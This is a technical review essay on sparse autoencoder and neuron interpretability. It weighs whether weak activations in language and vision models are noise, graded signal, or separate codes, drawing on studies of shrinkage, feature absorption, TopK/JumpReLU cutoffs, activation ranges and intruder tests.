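Psychologists have collected human ratings of how typical items are of their categories, which researchers can compare with models. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) combined three classic studies into a set of 1,049 items in 34 categories and tested more than 40 language models. The models grouped items into categories much as people do. But ranking items by how similar their representations were to the category name's matched human typicality only weakly, with a correlation below 0.2 for most models. *Beyond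 a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) repeated the comparison with sparse autoencoder features, mainly on the small model Gemma 3 270M. The number of active features an item shared with its category had essentially no correlation with human ratings.

These results count against a simple link between typicality and the model's representations, but neither study measured how strongly individual features activated. Bolik and colleagues treated each feature as either on or off. If a "bird" feature had an activation of 8 for "robin" and 3 for "penguin", as the typicality reading predicts, their measure would count it as on for both words.

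Their second experiment raises a problem for all three readings. They put up to five compatible adjectives in front of a noun and compared the features active on the noun before and after. A yellow shovel is just as much a shovel as one of unstated colour, so the features for "shovel" should stay active and the adjective should only add to them. But changes in the set of active features corresponded poorly to human judgements of how much the concept had changed. Among the features that dropped out, they distinguished those with a value near zero from those with a strongly negative value, which they interpreted as active suppression. A feature that the context has partly suppressed could be weakly active even when the concept is intense, certain and typical.

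## The view that weak activations are mostly noise

On this view, something other than a feature's concept usually causes its weak activations. "Noise" here means that an activation intended to measure one concept also varies with others. It doesn't have to be random, since the same text gives the same weak activation every time. Some of it comes from the model, whose directions for different concepts overlap, and some from the sparse autoencoder, whose training introduces errors.

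### Interference in the model

Suppose a feature is active at strength 10, and its direction has a cosine of 0.2 with w, the unit-length encoder weights of a second feature. The first feature adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 to w·x, the second feature's score before the bias and ReLU. If the bias is −1, the second feature has an activation of 1 even though its concept is absent. At strength 4, the first feature would add only 0.8, and the second would stay at zero. Interference therefore tends to produce weak activations on texts where another feature is strongly active.

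A sparse autoencoder can stop a particular neighbour from affecting a feature's score, because w doesn't have to match the feature's own direction d. In this example, tilting w until it is perpendicular to the neighbour lowers the score that the feature gets from its own concept by only 2%. But w can't be perpendicular to every other direction once those directions span the whole space, as they normally do when there are more features than dimensions.

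Many small overlaps can also add up. Suppose 300 features are active at strength 5 in a model with 4,096 dimensions, and their directions are random relative to w. Each direction's cosine with w is typically about 1/64 in size, and the contributions partly cancel because some are positive and others negative. Their total is typically about 1.4 above or below zero (5 × √300 / 64). It exceeds 4, enough to overcome a bias of −4, on about 0.16% of tokens.

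That is enough to matter if the concept is rare. If it occurs on one token in a thousand, about 60% of the tokens that activate the feature will be noise, even if the feature never misses its concept. The feature will be barely active on nearly all of those noise tokens. Real directions aren't random, and related concepts probably overlap more than unrelated ones, so real interference should often come from related concepts.

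### Errors in the dictionary

The usual training penalty on activation, known as the L1 penalty, causes shrinkage, which means that activations come out too low. Take one feature with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of a. Training looks for the activation f that minimizes

(a − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, a true strength of 10 becomes 9 (a 10% loss), a strength of 2 becomes 1 (a 50% loss), and a strength of 0.8 becomes 0. A real encoder uses the same weights on every input, so its errors won't follow this formula exactly.

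Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstructions from standard sparse autoencoders were systematically too small, and that a larger sparsity penalty weight λ made this worse. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests the activations more directly by keeping the set of active features fixed on each input and adjusting only their strengths to get the best reconstruction. For an autoencoder trained with the L1 penalty, this raised the strengths by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of its reconstruction gap.

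Shrinkage is a dictionary error that makes real signals look weaker than they are, which is a reason not to dismiss every low value. It doesn't create activations where the concept is absent, and it isn't the only dictionary error. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues corrected the activation strengths in a standard autoencoder without changing its directions, they recovered only a small part of the improvement from their own design. They attributed the rest to better directions.

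A direction can be wrong because it blends several concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, traced this to the limit on how many features may be active on an average input. They generated artificial data from five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. One of the five tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder that could use an average of two features per input recovered all five directions. When the limit was 1.8, the directions for the other four each absorbed some of that feature's direction, even though training had started from the correct solution.

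The autoencoder blends feature directions because this improves reconstruction when too few features are available. If feature B often occurs with feature A, adding a little of A's direction to B's lets the autoencoder reconstruct part of A whenever B is active, without using a separate feature for A. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, and limited the autoencoder to five at a time. The blended directions had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true ones, so training favoured blending.

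If B's encoder weights absorb 0.2 of A's direction, A at strength 10 adds 2 to B's score, as in the interference example. But here A and B are perpendicular in the model, and the overlap exists only in the dictionary. Features that rarely occur together blend negatively. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry feature with a negative component of Harry Potter, which would activate less than it should on a text about both. Blending can therefore weaken genuine activations as well as create false ones.

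Evidence from real language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and measured how far the features' directions line up with arbitrary inputs. Most features should be irrelevant to any given input and barely line up with it. In one layer of Gemma, these values spread widely around zero when about 10 features were active per token, and much more narrowly at 200. The dictionaries also predicted labelled concepts best at around 200. Many public dictionaries allow fewer than 100 active features per token, which the researchers consider too few.

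Dictionary errors also affect features that are important to the reconstruction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which up to 99.9% of the variance in activity lies along a single direction. Many different combinations of features can reproduce that component, so each training run builds it differently. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, two runs shared 73–99.5% of their top 50 features in the affected models, up from 4–39.5%. Treating the weak part of a dictionary as noise and assuming that the rest is reliable would therefore be a mistake.

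### Designs that set small values to zero

If weak activations are mostly noise, an obvious remedy is to remove them. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain why an ordinary ReLU does this badly. Their example is a feature whose score is high when its concept is present and low, but not always negative, when the concept is absent. A ReLU lets the low positive scores through. A more negative bias can block them, but it also reduces the high scores. JumpReLU avoids both problems by using a separate threshold. The table below compares the three approaches with a cutoff of 3.

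| What produces the score | Score | ReLU, no bias | ReLU, bias −3 | JumpReLU, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept clearly present | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Concept moderately present | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Concept faintly present | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Interference only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

JumpReLU preserves the strengths of the first two rows, but no cutoff can separate the last two, because their scores are the same.

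The way JumpReLU autoencoders learn their thresholds doesn't separate noise from genuine weak activations either. Training adds a fixed penalty λ to the loss for each active feature, however strong it is. In the simplest case, where active features don't overlap, leaving out an accurate activation of strength z adds z² to the squared error, so keeping it lowers the loss only if z² is greater than λ. With λ = 9, the threshold is 3, and the autoencoder drops a genuine activation of 2 because keeping it would reduce the error by only 4. Activations below the threshold improve reconstruction too little to offset the penalty, but they may still carry information.

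The gated design, also from 2024, calculates separately whether each feature is active and how strongly. Applying the sparsity penalty only to the first calculation solves the shrinkage problem. In the version that Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommend, the two calculations share most of their weights, and the result is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU. In a blind comparison, people found gated features about as interpretable as standard ones. But the raters paid particular attention to the strongest examples, so the comparison provides little evidence about weak activations.

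There is better evidence for TopK, which keeps only the k highest values on each input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reported that by setting small activations to zero, TopK made randomly chosen active examples of a feature more consistent in meaning. For GPT-2 Small, they used up to 16 examples that activated a feature to describe it as short patterns of tokens, then checked how many of 16 other active examples fitted those patterns. TopK features scored more than 1.5 times as high as ReLU features in dictionaries of the same size with similar numbers of active features per token. Their patterns were only slightly worse at predicting when the feature would be active. Gao and colleagues concluded that TopK features had fewer spurious activations.

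That fits with *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where Anthropic's researchers saw a gain in specificity when they rounded weak activations to zero. The small increase in reconstruction error is weaker evidence for the noise view than it looks, because the error depends on the square of an activation's strength. Removing an activation of 1 adds only about a hundredth as much error as removing an activation of 10, even if both are equally meaningful. Ablation experiments that measure changes in the model's output are a better test of whether weak activations matter.

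Cutoffs can also remove useful signals. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that some TopK features that looked interpretable from their top examples stopped activating when a text was reworded without changing its meaning. This happened mostly to rare features, and the distance between a feature's value and the cutoff helped predict it. If the values near the cutoff were only noise, it would be hard to explain why losing them made features less reliable.

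Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed a related weakness of TopK by applying the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so that some inputs could have more active features than others. This gave better reconstructions of activity in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B at the same average number of active features, so a fixed limit on each input had evidently been removing useful values from some inputs. Researchers still have to choose the average, and a low average that removes more weak activations may also produce the blended directions that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found.

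### SuperActivators

Goldberg and colleagues argue more broadly that only high values are reliable. They score each token by the dot product of its activation with a concept's direction, and call tokens with extremely high scores SuperActivators. To test how informative the scores are, they compared tokens inside a labelled image region or text passage with tokens from samples that didn't contain the concept. They left out the surrounding tokens in samples that did contain it because attention can spread the concept to them.

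The scores of tokens without the concept were roughly normally distributed around zero. In early layers, the scores of tokens with the concept overlapped heavily with this distribution. The two groups became more distinct in deeper layers. A minority of the in-concept scores moved into a long upper tail, while many of the others stayed in the same range as tokens without the concept. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the "person" direction gave fairly high scores to the same region as the "animal" direction, although no person was there. Many of the car's tokens scored no higher than the background.

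In the image dataset mentioned earlier, about 40% of in-concept tokens scored above a certain level, compared with only 2% of other tokens. A score above that level is therefore 20 times as likely for an in-concept token as for another token. A score below it is about 0.6 times as likely (60% against 98%), so a low score is only weak evidence that a token is outside the concept. The text datasets generally had even smaller shares of clearly separated tokens.

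Goldberg and colleagues explain the tail by the attention heads described earlier, which read a concept's direction with strength γ and write back along it with strength λ. If the concept corresponds to a single direction and nothing else affects the scores, the gap Δ between two tokens changes as follows in one layer:

new Δ = (1 + λγV) × Δ

V is the attention-weighted variance of the scores, averaged as the attending token's score moves across the gap. It is positive unless all scores are equal, so every gap grows and the tokens stay in the same order. In the earlier example with 100 tokens, V was about 0.26 between the tokens at 0 and 1 and about 1.76 between those at 2 and 3, so the second gap grew much more.

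A second theorem explains why the gaps can grow faster at the top. The growth rate rises with the score if the attention-weighted scores have a positive skew, with a few far above the rest. The curvature of the update equals λγ² times the third central moment of those scores, a measure of their asymmetry. The head therefore exaggerates an existing tail, but the theory doesn't explain how the initial asymmetry arises.

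Real heads also respond to other things, and other parts of the model change the scores. Goldberg and colleagues show that a similar result holds if these disturbances are limited, but only for large enough gaps. Suppose λ = 1, γV = 0.5, and the scores cover a range of 10. If the disturbances to the values that determine attention are at most 0.1, with no other noise, the theorem allows an error of up to 2.5 in the new gap. A gap of 5 would still be at least 5 after one layer. A gap of 1 should grow to 1.5, but the error could eliminate it or reverse the order of the tokens. This is a worst case, but it shows why small differences between scores could be unreliable even when large ones are not.

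The researchers found heads with the required alignment for every concept in every model they tested, with a median of six per concept. Removing these heads shrank the gap at the top more than removing random ones did in 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model.

To detect whether a concept was anywhere in an image or text, they checked whether the highest token score exceeded a threshold. The table below gives F1 scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. The alternatives included using a special token that summarizes the whole input and asking the model whether the concept was present.

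| Dataset | Average over all tokens | Best alternative | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (reviews) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The largest gain was 0.14, on COCO. The best threshold varied by concept, usually within the top 5–10% of in-concept scores. Even so, a fixed threshold at the top 10% beat the best alternative on seven of eight datasets.

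### What weak scores may still contain

The threshold has to be this high partly because of the detection rule. A single token above the threshold counts as a detection, so every additional token adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose an image has 500 tokens and doesn't contain the concept. If each token independently has a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, about ten will. Even if the chance is only 1 in 10,000, about 5% of such images will produce a false positive. Lowering the threshold would therefore harm detection even if moderate scores were quite informative.

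Weak scores could also be informative when averaged over many tokens. Suppose tokens without the concept have an average score of 0, tokens with it have an average of 0.5, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. A single token's score is poor evidence of the concept, but the average of 100 independent tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the expected averages with and without the concept are five standard deviations apart. Real tokens aren't independent, and the concept may be present in only a few of them, so the benefit of averaging would be smaller.

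Averaging did worse than using the strongest token in these experiments, but the average included every token in the sample, even those unrelated to the concept. Averaging still did much better than using a randomly chosen token, which scored 0.41 on COCO. The strongest tokens also contribute to the average, so this doesn't prove that the weak ones helped. A direct test would leave out the strongest tokens and measure how well the rest detect the concept.

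The main results for linear separators also don't fully carry over to features from sparse autoencoders. When Goldberg and colleagues tested such features on CLIP, an image model, and Gemma, a language model, using the highest token activation worked about as well as averaging over all tokens. The scores were 0.578 and 0.579 on COCO, and 0.631 for both methods on El Capitan. Detection was similar whether the threshold admitted a small or a large share of in-concept activations.

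They suggest the sparsity penalty is responsible, because it suppresses weak responses and reduces the contrast between moderate and strong ones. If so, a sparse autoencoder may already have removed much of the noise that makes weak scores unreliable for other directions. The weak activations that remain could then be more informative than the SuperActivator results suggest.

Labeling whole passages may make the scores look noisier than they are. If a passage is labeled "joy", every word in it counts as an example of joy, including words like "the". The model may not represent joy on every word, so a low score on some of them could be accurate.

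A low score on a token that does represent the concept may also have the same origin as a high one. In the noiseless theory, the tokens in the tail are those that already scored higher before attention widened the gaps. The same earlier components could have produced all the initial scores. The weak scores would then share the first part of their mechanism with the strong ones, though they would still be poor evidence that a token represents the concept, because they overlap with the scores of unrelated tokens.

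## The view that different activation ranges do different jobs

On this view, a neuron or feature can respond strongly to one thing and weakly to something unrelated. A label based on the examples that activate it most strongly would then be wrong about the rest.

The view combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that weak and strong activations come from different upstream pathways. The second is that the strength itself encodes, for later layers, which concept is present, so that an activation of 3 might mean a dog and 8 might mean skiing. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim, and much of it comes from neurons, which researchers already knew to be polysemantic.

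### Snow, dogs and birds

The clearest example is a neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, had found that a neuron's strongest activations account for only a small part of its effect on the output, so they looked for a way to describe the whole range. For each image, they estimated the probability that each concept on a list was present, using either existing labels or a second model that matches images with words. They then fitted the neuron's activation as a weighted sum of at most ten of these probabilities. With invented numbers, an explanation might be

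activation = 8 × P(skiing) + 3 × P(dog)

To see how the concepts varied with activation strength, they divided each neuron's range, from zero to its maximum, into eight equal intervals and counted the images from each class in each interval. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Neuron 140 responded to birds across the range, but the kinds of bird changed with strength.

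If dogs and snow activate neuron 136 through different earlier neurons, its weak and strong activations have different mechanisms. But the formula describes images, and doesn't show which components supplied the activation. ImageNet, which this network was trained on, includes huskies and dog sleds, so some of the dogs may have activated the neuron because they were standing in snow. Each image's activation was also averaged over all its positions, so a low value could come from a strong response to a small patch of snow. Comparing huskies on grass with other dogs on snow would help show whether the neuron was responding to the dogs or to the snow.

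The example does little to support the claim about coding. In the invented formula, a dog produces an activation of 3, but so does an unclear picture with a 3/8 chance of showing skiing. A dog on a ski slope produces 11. Later layers would need other neurons to tell the first two cases apart. Dogs fall in a lower range only because their weight in the formula is smaller.

Oikarinen and Weng chose these two neurons as examples that their method explained well. Across all the neurons in the same layer, the better version of the method predicted activations on new images with an average correlation of 0.38. That was twice the correlation of the best earlier method, but it corresponds to only about 14% of the variance, so most of these neurons' behavior remains undescribed. The researchers think that many neurons have no short explanation.

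### Five ranges per neuron

A year earlier, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, had given each range a label of its own. They worked mainly with the last layer of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and with images in which people had marked the objects, parts and colours. For each neuron, a clustering algorithm sorted all the nonzero activations into five ranges. A search program then looked for the combination of up to three concepts, such as "street AND NOT car", that best matched the image regions where the activation fell within a given range. The measure of fit was

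overlap of the two regions / total area covered by either

If the neuron's activation falls in the range at 100 pixels, the concept covers 150 pixels, and 50 pixels are in both sets, the score is 50/200, or 0.25.

The lowest range mostly had labels such as "black OR blue OR grey". To find out whether these labels meant anything, the researchers ran the same procedure on untrained networks and got similar labels for every range. They therefore treated these as default labels and called a range "unspecialized" if it had one. In the trained network, the lowest range was unspecialized in 93% of neurons, the next in 37%, the middle one in 1%, and the top two in none. DenseNet161, whose activations could be negative, had default labels mostly in the middle range, where values are close to zero. Strongly negative values usually had specific labels.

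For the lowest range, this result fits the noise view better than the idea that it does a second job. But its unspecialized activations still affected the output, since masking them changed 9.7% of the network's predictions, compared with 11.6–13.8% for each of the other four ranges.

The evidence for different jobs comes from the ranges above the lowest. Neuron 368 had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, while neuron 455 responded to streets throughout, in increasingly specific settings. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic over the full range, though they warn that these judgements are subjective. Mu and Andreas had earlier reported 31%, but they considered only the top activations.

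The comparison also exaggerates the difference, because a neuron counted as free of polysemanticity only if the labels for all five ranges were related. Suppose each range had an independent 31% chance of an unrelated concept in its label. The chance of an unrelated concept in at least one of the five labels would then be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. Real ranges aren't independent, but the calculation shows that checking five labels instead of one could produce most of the increase, even if weak activations were no more mixed than strong ones.

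The labels fit loosely. On average, only 22% of the area where the neuron was active fell on the labelled concept in the top range, and 25% in the range below. Two such labels can be unrelated even when the neuron is responding to something both kinds of image share.

Some of the differences between ranges may also come from the edges of a single response. La Rosa and colleagues observed that lower activations often cover the surroundings of an object and higher ones the object itself. The activation map of a neuron in the last layer is much coarser than the image, and enlarging it by interpolation surrounds each strong response with a ring of intermediate values. If the neuron detects towers, the ring will often fall on sky, and the search may label the middle range "sky". The clustering algorithm would return five ranges even if the activations formed a smooth continuum. With more than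 five ranges, many labels were repeated.

### Bell curves in language models

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, make the most explicit case that different activation ranges do different jobs. They tested three older language models fine-tuned to classify text (BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2) and Llama-3.2-3B, a 2024 model that they prompted with examples instead of fine-tuning. The datasets were labeled by news topic, emotion, movie-review sentiment or type of encyclopedia article. The researchers use "neuron" to mean one entry in the list of numbers that a layer passes on.

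They sorted each neuron's activations by the class of the text. Within a class, the values nearly always formed an approximate bell curve, and different classes often had different averages. Their method, NeuronLens, assigns each class c a range on each neuron:

range = [μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

Here μ is the neuron's average activation on texts of class c, σ is the standard deviation, and τ sets the width. They used τ = 2.5, which covers about 98.8% of a true bell curve.

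To test the ranges, they tried to erase one class from a model while leaving the others intact. They selected the 30% or 50% of neurons with the largest average activation for that class, ignoring sign. They then set these neurons to zero either on every text or only when the value fell within the class's range. On Llama, with the 14 types of encyclopedia article, both methods lowered accuracy on the target class by about 99 percentage points. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 91 points when they zeroed whole neurons and still fell by 66 when they zeroed only the range. This 25-point difference is the largest reduction in side effects. On GPT-2, with the same articles, zeroing only the range reduced the loss on the other classes from 15 points to 1.5. On BERT, neither method lowered accuracy on the other classes.

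Zeroing the range also damaged Llama's general abilities less than zeroing whole neurons did. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as predictions get worse, went from 7.0 to 7.9 with the range zeroed and to 12.2 with whole neurons zeroed.

The ranges overlap a good deal. For every pair of classes, the researchers measured how much the two classes' activations overlapped on each neuron. The table shows how many comparisons had little overlap and how many had a lot.

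| Model | Dataset | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encyclopedia articles | 86% | 4% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56% | 12% |
| BERT | News topics | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-2 | Encyclopedia articles | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-2 | News topics | 23% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Encyclopedia articles | 27% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions | 4% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | News topics | 18% | 28% |

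The separation is cleanest in BERT and weakest in Llama, the only one of the three models not fine-tuned on these classes. Fine-tuning probably caused some of the separation, because training a model to classify texts pushes the class averages apart near the output, and most of the tests used neurons there. In GPT-2, the classes overlapped substantially in the early layers and began to separate around the fifth or sixth of its 12 layers.

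### One graded computation can produce the same ranges

A neuron can have different average activations on different topics while doing the same job. Suppose a neuron only measures how technical a text is. Its average activation is 2 on sports news, 5 on business news and 8 on science news, with a standard deviation of 1 each time. The NeuronLens range for science runs from 5.5 to 10.5. Suppose the model classifies the topic by comparing three scores based on the activation x: 0 for sports, x − 3.5 for business and 2x − 10 for science.

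| Topic | Average activation | Texts within the science range | Sports score | Business score | Science score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 2 | 0.02% | 0 | −1.5 | −6 |
| Business | 5 | 31% | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Science | 8 | 99% | 0 | 4.5 | 6 |

The neuron carries out one computation and every topic's score is a linear function of its activation, yet each topic has a range in which it outscores the others. Zeroing only the science range would disrupt nearly all the science texts but less than a third of the business texts, while zeroing the whole neuron would affect every text. We should therefore expect the erasure results whenever the averages differ, whatever the reason.

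The example texts in Haider and colleagues' study also look more like a gradient than a set of separate jobs. One neuron in Llama responded to science and technology news. Texts near the middle of its activation range were about computer chips. Texts near the top mixed science with business, as in a story about subscription prices for Wi-Fi hotspots. A story at the bottom, about gene changes that produced marathon runners, combined science with sport. The researchers used a language model to identify the themes and gave it the possible labels and each text's position in the range, so the labelling wasn't blind.

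A low activation can also be a strong one, because these neurons can take negative values. If a neuron averages −3 on one class and +3 on another, the two classes occupy different ranges but have equally strong activations. A neuron with large values on all text ranks highly for every class, so the selection method counts it as polysemantic even if it doesn't respond to any of the classes.

Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, studied the first two layers of GPT2-XL, a large version of GPT-2 from 2019. They summarize their earlier work, in which they grouped each neuron's strongly activating tokens by meaning and found that the groups were spread across the same activation ranges. Haider and colleagues also found overlap in GPT-2's early layers, so the two sets of results may describe different depths rather than contradict each other.

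Pichat and colleagues propose that a neuron's strongest tokens activate several of its upstream neurons at once, while weaker tokens activate mainly one. Weak activations would then seem unrelated because each comes from a different part of the same sum, much like those for Alcatraz and the other suspension bridge in the Golden Gate Bridge example. Weak activations would have several causes, but no category would have its own activation range.

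To test this, they compared the 10 most and 10 least activating of each neuron's top 100 tokens with the groups of tokens that the neuron shared with its most strongly connected upstream neurons. The most activating tokens were closer in meaning to these groups, on average, in 78% of 614 neurons. But the average gap was 0.027 in cosine similarity, and the difference was statistically significant in 23% of individual neurons. They also measured similarity of meaning rather than what each upstream neuron contributed. All 100 tokens are among the strongest for their neuron, so the results may not extend to weak activations.

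### Magnitude as a code

The best evidence that strength can carry separate content comes from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them in order. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and stores its memory in a single list of numbers. In the smallest networks, this list had only 48 or 64 numbers.

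These networks stored each symbol along the same direction wherever it appeared, and used the length along that direction to represent its position. As they read the sequence, they gradually reduced how much each new symbol changed the memory. Suppose the first symbol is stored at a strength of 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.01. The sequence B, A, B becomes

1.01 × B + 0.1 × A

The network outputs the strongest symbol, B, then receives B as its next input and subtracts it at strength 1. This leaves 0.1 × A + 0.01 × B, where A is strongest, so the network outputs A next. Subtracting A leaves the final B. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to read the next. If the sequence had been B, A, A, the strength along B would have been 1 instead of 1.01, so a difference of 0.01 can determine the third symbol.

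They tested this account by editing the memory. To replace the symbol at position j, they added

sⱼ × (direction of the new symbol − direction of the old symbol)

where sⱼ is a scale learned for that position. They compared this with edits that assumed each position, or each pair of neighbouring symbols, had its own set of directions. The table shows how often the edited memory produced the intended sequence.

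| Size of memory | Separate directions for each position | Separate directions for each pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

When the researchers removed most of the scale's dependence on position, the accuracy of the onion edit at size 64 fell to 21%, so the strengths are essential to how the small networks work. Csordás and colleagues suggest that these networks rely on strengths because they lack room for separate directions. Representing 30 symbols in nine positions would take 270 separate directions in a memory of 64 numbers, while an onion takes only 30.

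But the onion edit also works in the large networks, which do have separate directions for each position. A successful edit shows that a description is good enough to control the network, but other descriptions may be good enough too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports a more serious version of this problem. It used flexible non-linear maps to locate variables inside a network, and the resulting edits were almost perfect throughout training, even when the network itself still performed poorly. A sufficiently flexible map can evidently learn the task itself. This is less of a worry for the small networks because the onion edit is much more restricted, with one direction per symbol and a simple formula for the scale.

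In onions, strong and weak activations share a cause but differ in content, which is the opposite of neuron 136. A strong B and a weak B both come from the network reading the symbol B, with the write to memory scaled down by different amounts, but one means "B came first" and the other means "B came third". Finding the same upstream pathways behind a weak and a strong activation would therefore not guarantee that they mean the same thing.

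We don't know whether language models use such a code. Csordás and colleagues suspect that it could also arise in transformers, which must fit many features into a limited space, but they didn't test this. Their task suits the code unusually well, because each symbol is either present or absent and the network reads the symbols back in a fixed order. In a language model, a feature's strength may also vary with intensity, confidence or interference. An error of 0.1 would be harmless to a feature at strength 5, but as large as the onion's entire second layer in the example.

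### From neurons to features

Sparse autoencoders are meant to split polysemantic neurons into separate features, and Gorton used them to split a neuron that responded to two orientations of curve. If one also split neuron 136 into a snow feature and a dog feature, we would learn nothing about either feature's weak activations from the neuron's two ranges. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some polysemanticity may go unnoticed in low activations, but that suggestion needs evidence from features themselves.

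Haider and colleagues ran their erasure test on sparse autoencoder features, using the encyclopedia articles. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features, they selected 81 per class and set them to zero, either always or only when their activations fell within the range for the class. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 17 points when they always zeroed the features and by 14 when they zeroed them only within the range. In a dictionary of about 65,000 features, the losses were 18 and 10 points.

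The effect on perplexity was much larger. In the smaller dictionary, removing the features completely raised perplexity by 9.5, while removing only the range raised it by 1.0. Most of the increase therefore came from losing activations outside the range, which suggests the model was using them on other text. But these activations could have been stronger or weaker than those in the range, and the test doesn't show whether they came from a different computation or from the same one responding to different text.

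## Whether strong and weak examples look alike

The three views predict different things about a feature's examples. If weak activations come from the same computation as strong ones, but with less evidence in the input, weak examples should resemble strong ones, perhaps as fainter or less typical cases. If weak activations are mostly noise, weak examples should have little in common even with each other. If different activation ranges have different functions, weak examples should resemble each other but not the strong ones. Researchers have tested these predictions by showing examples to people and language models.

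### Finding the intruder

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose tested sparse autoencoder features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, without using labels. A judge sees five texts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature and come from the same activation decile. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The judge has to find the intruder, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Highlighting marks the tokens where the feature is active, and about as many randomly chosen tokens in the intruder, so the highlighting alone doesn't give it away.

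The two researchers judged the examples themselves, without knowing which decile they came from. Across 56 features, they found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, took the same test, and its scores ranked the features in a similar order (correlation 0.85).

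Accuracy fell by up to 20% from the strongest decile to the weakest but stayed well above chance. If weak examples had nothing in common, the judge would have seen five unrelated texts and could only have guessed, so these weak activations aren't all random noise. However, the test used TopK autoencoders with k = 32, which left out many weak activations that other designs would have let through.

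For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the lowest deciles, while it fell more steeply for other features. This is partly because Paulo and Belrose grouped the features by average accuracy over all deciles. A feature that scored 100% in the upper five deciles and 50% in the lower five would average 75% and miss the top group, which started at 80%. The result shows that some features have consistent weak examples, but we can't infer that a feature with clear strong examples will also have clear weak ones.

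Averaging over deciles can hide any effect of strength. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the intruder test on a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, and 61 of 141 features scored above chance. The test sampled every populated decile but gave each feature a single average score. An average of 60% could mean 60% in every decile, or 100% in the upper half and chance accuracy in the lower half.

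The intruder test also can't detect when a feature responds strongly to one thing and weakly to another, because it never shows weak and strong examples together. A feature whose strong examples were all about skiing and whose weak examples were all about dogs could get a perfect score in every decile.

### Mixing strong and weak examples

Paulo and Belrose therefore ran a second version in which all five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile than the other four. They used Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from 2024, as the judge, with no human comparison. The table shows the expected results for different kinds of feature when the two deciles are far apart. Paulo and Belrose give the predictions for binary and graded features, and the other two follow from similar reasoning.

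| Kind of feature | One weak example among four strong | One strong example among four weak |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, with one meaning | About 20% | About 20% |
| Graded, with strength showing how much of one property is present | Above 20% | Equally far above 20% |
| Mixed, with a separate meaning in each range | High | High |
| Mixed, with one meaning when strong and a jumble when weak | High | Below 20% |
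| Llama's results | 51% | About 13% |

Accuracy should also rise steadily as the deciles get further apart if the feature is graded, but jump at the boundary between activation ranges if each range has a separate meaning.

Llama's score of 13% is the most informative result. Llama did worse than guessing because it tended to pick a weak example as the odd one out instead of the strong one. This makes sense if some weak examples look unrelated to the rest.

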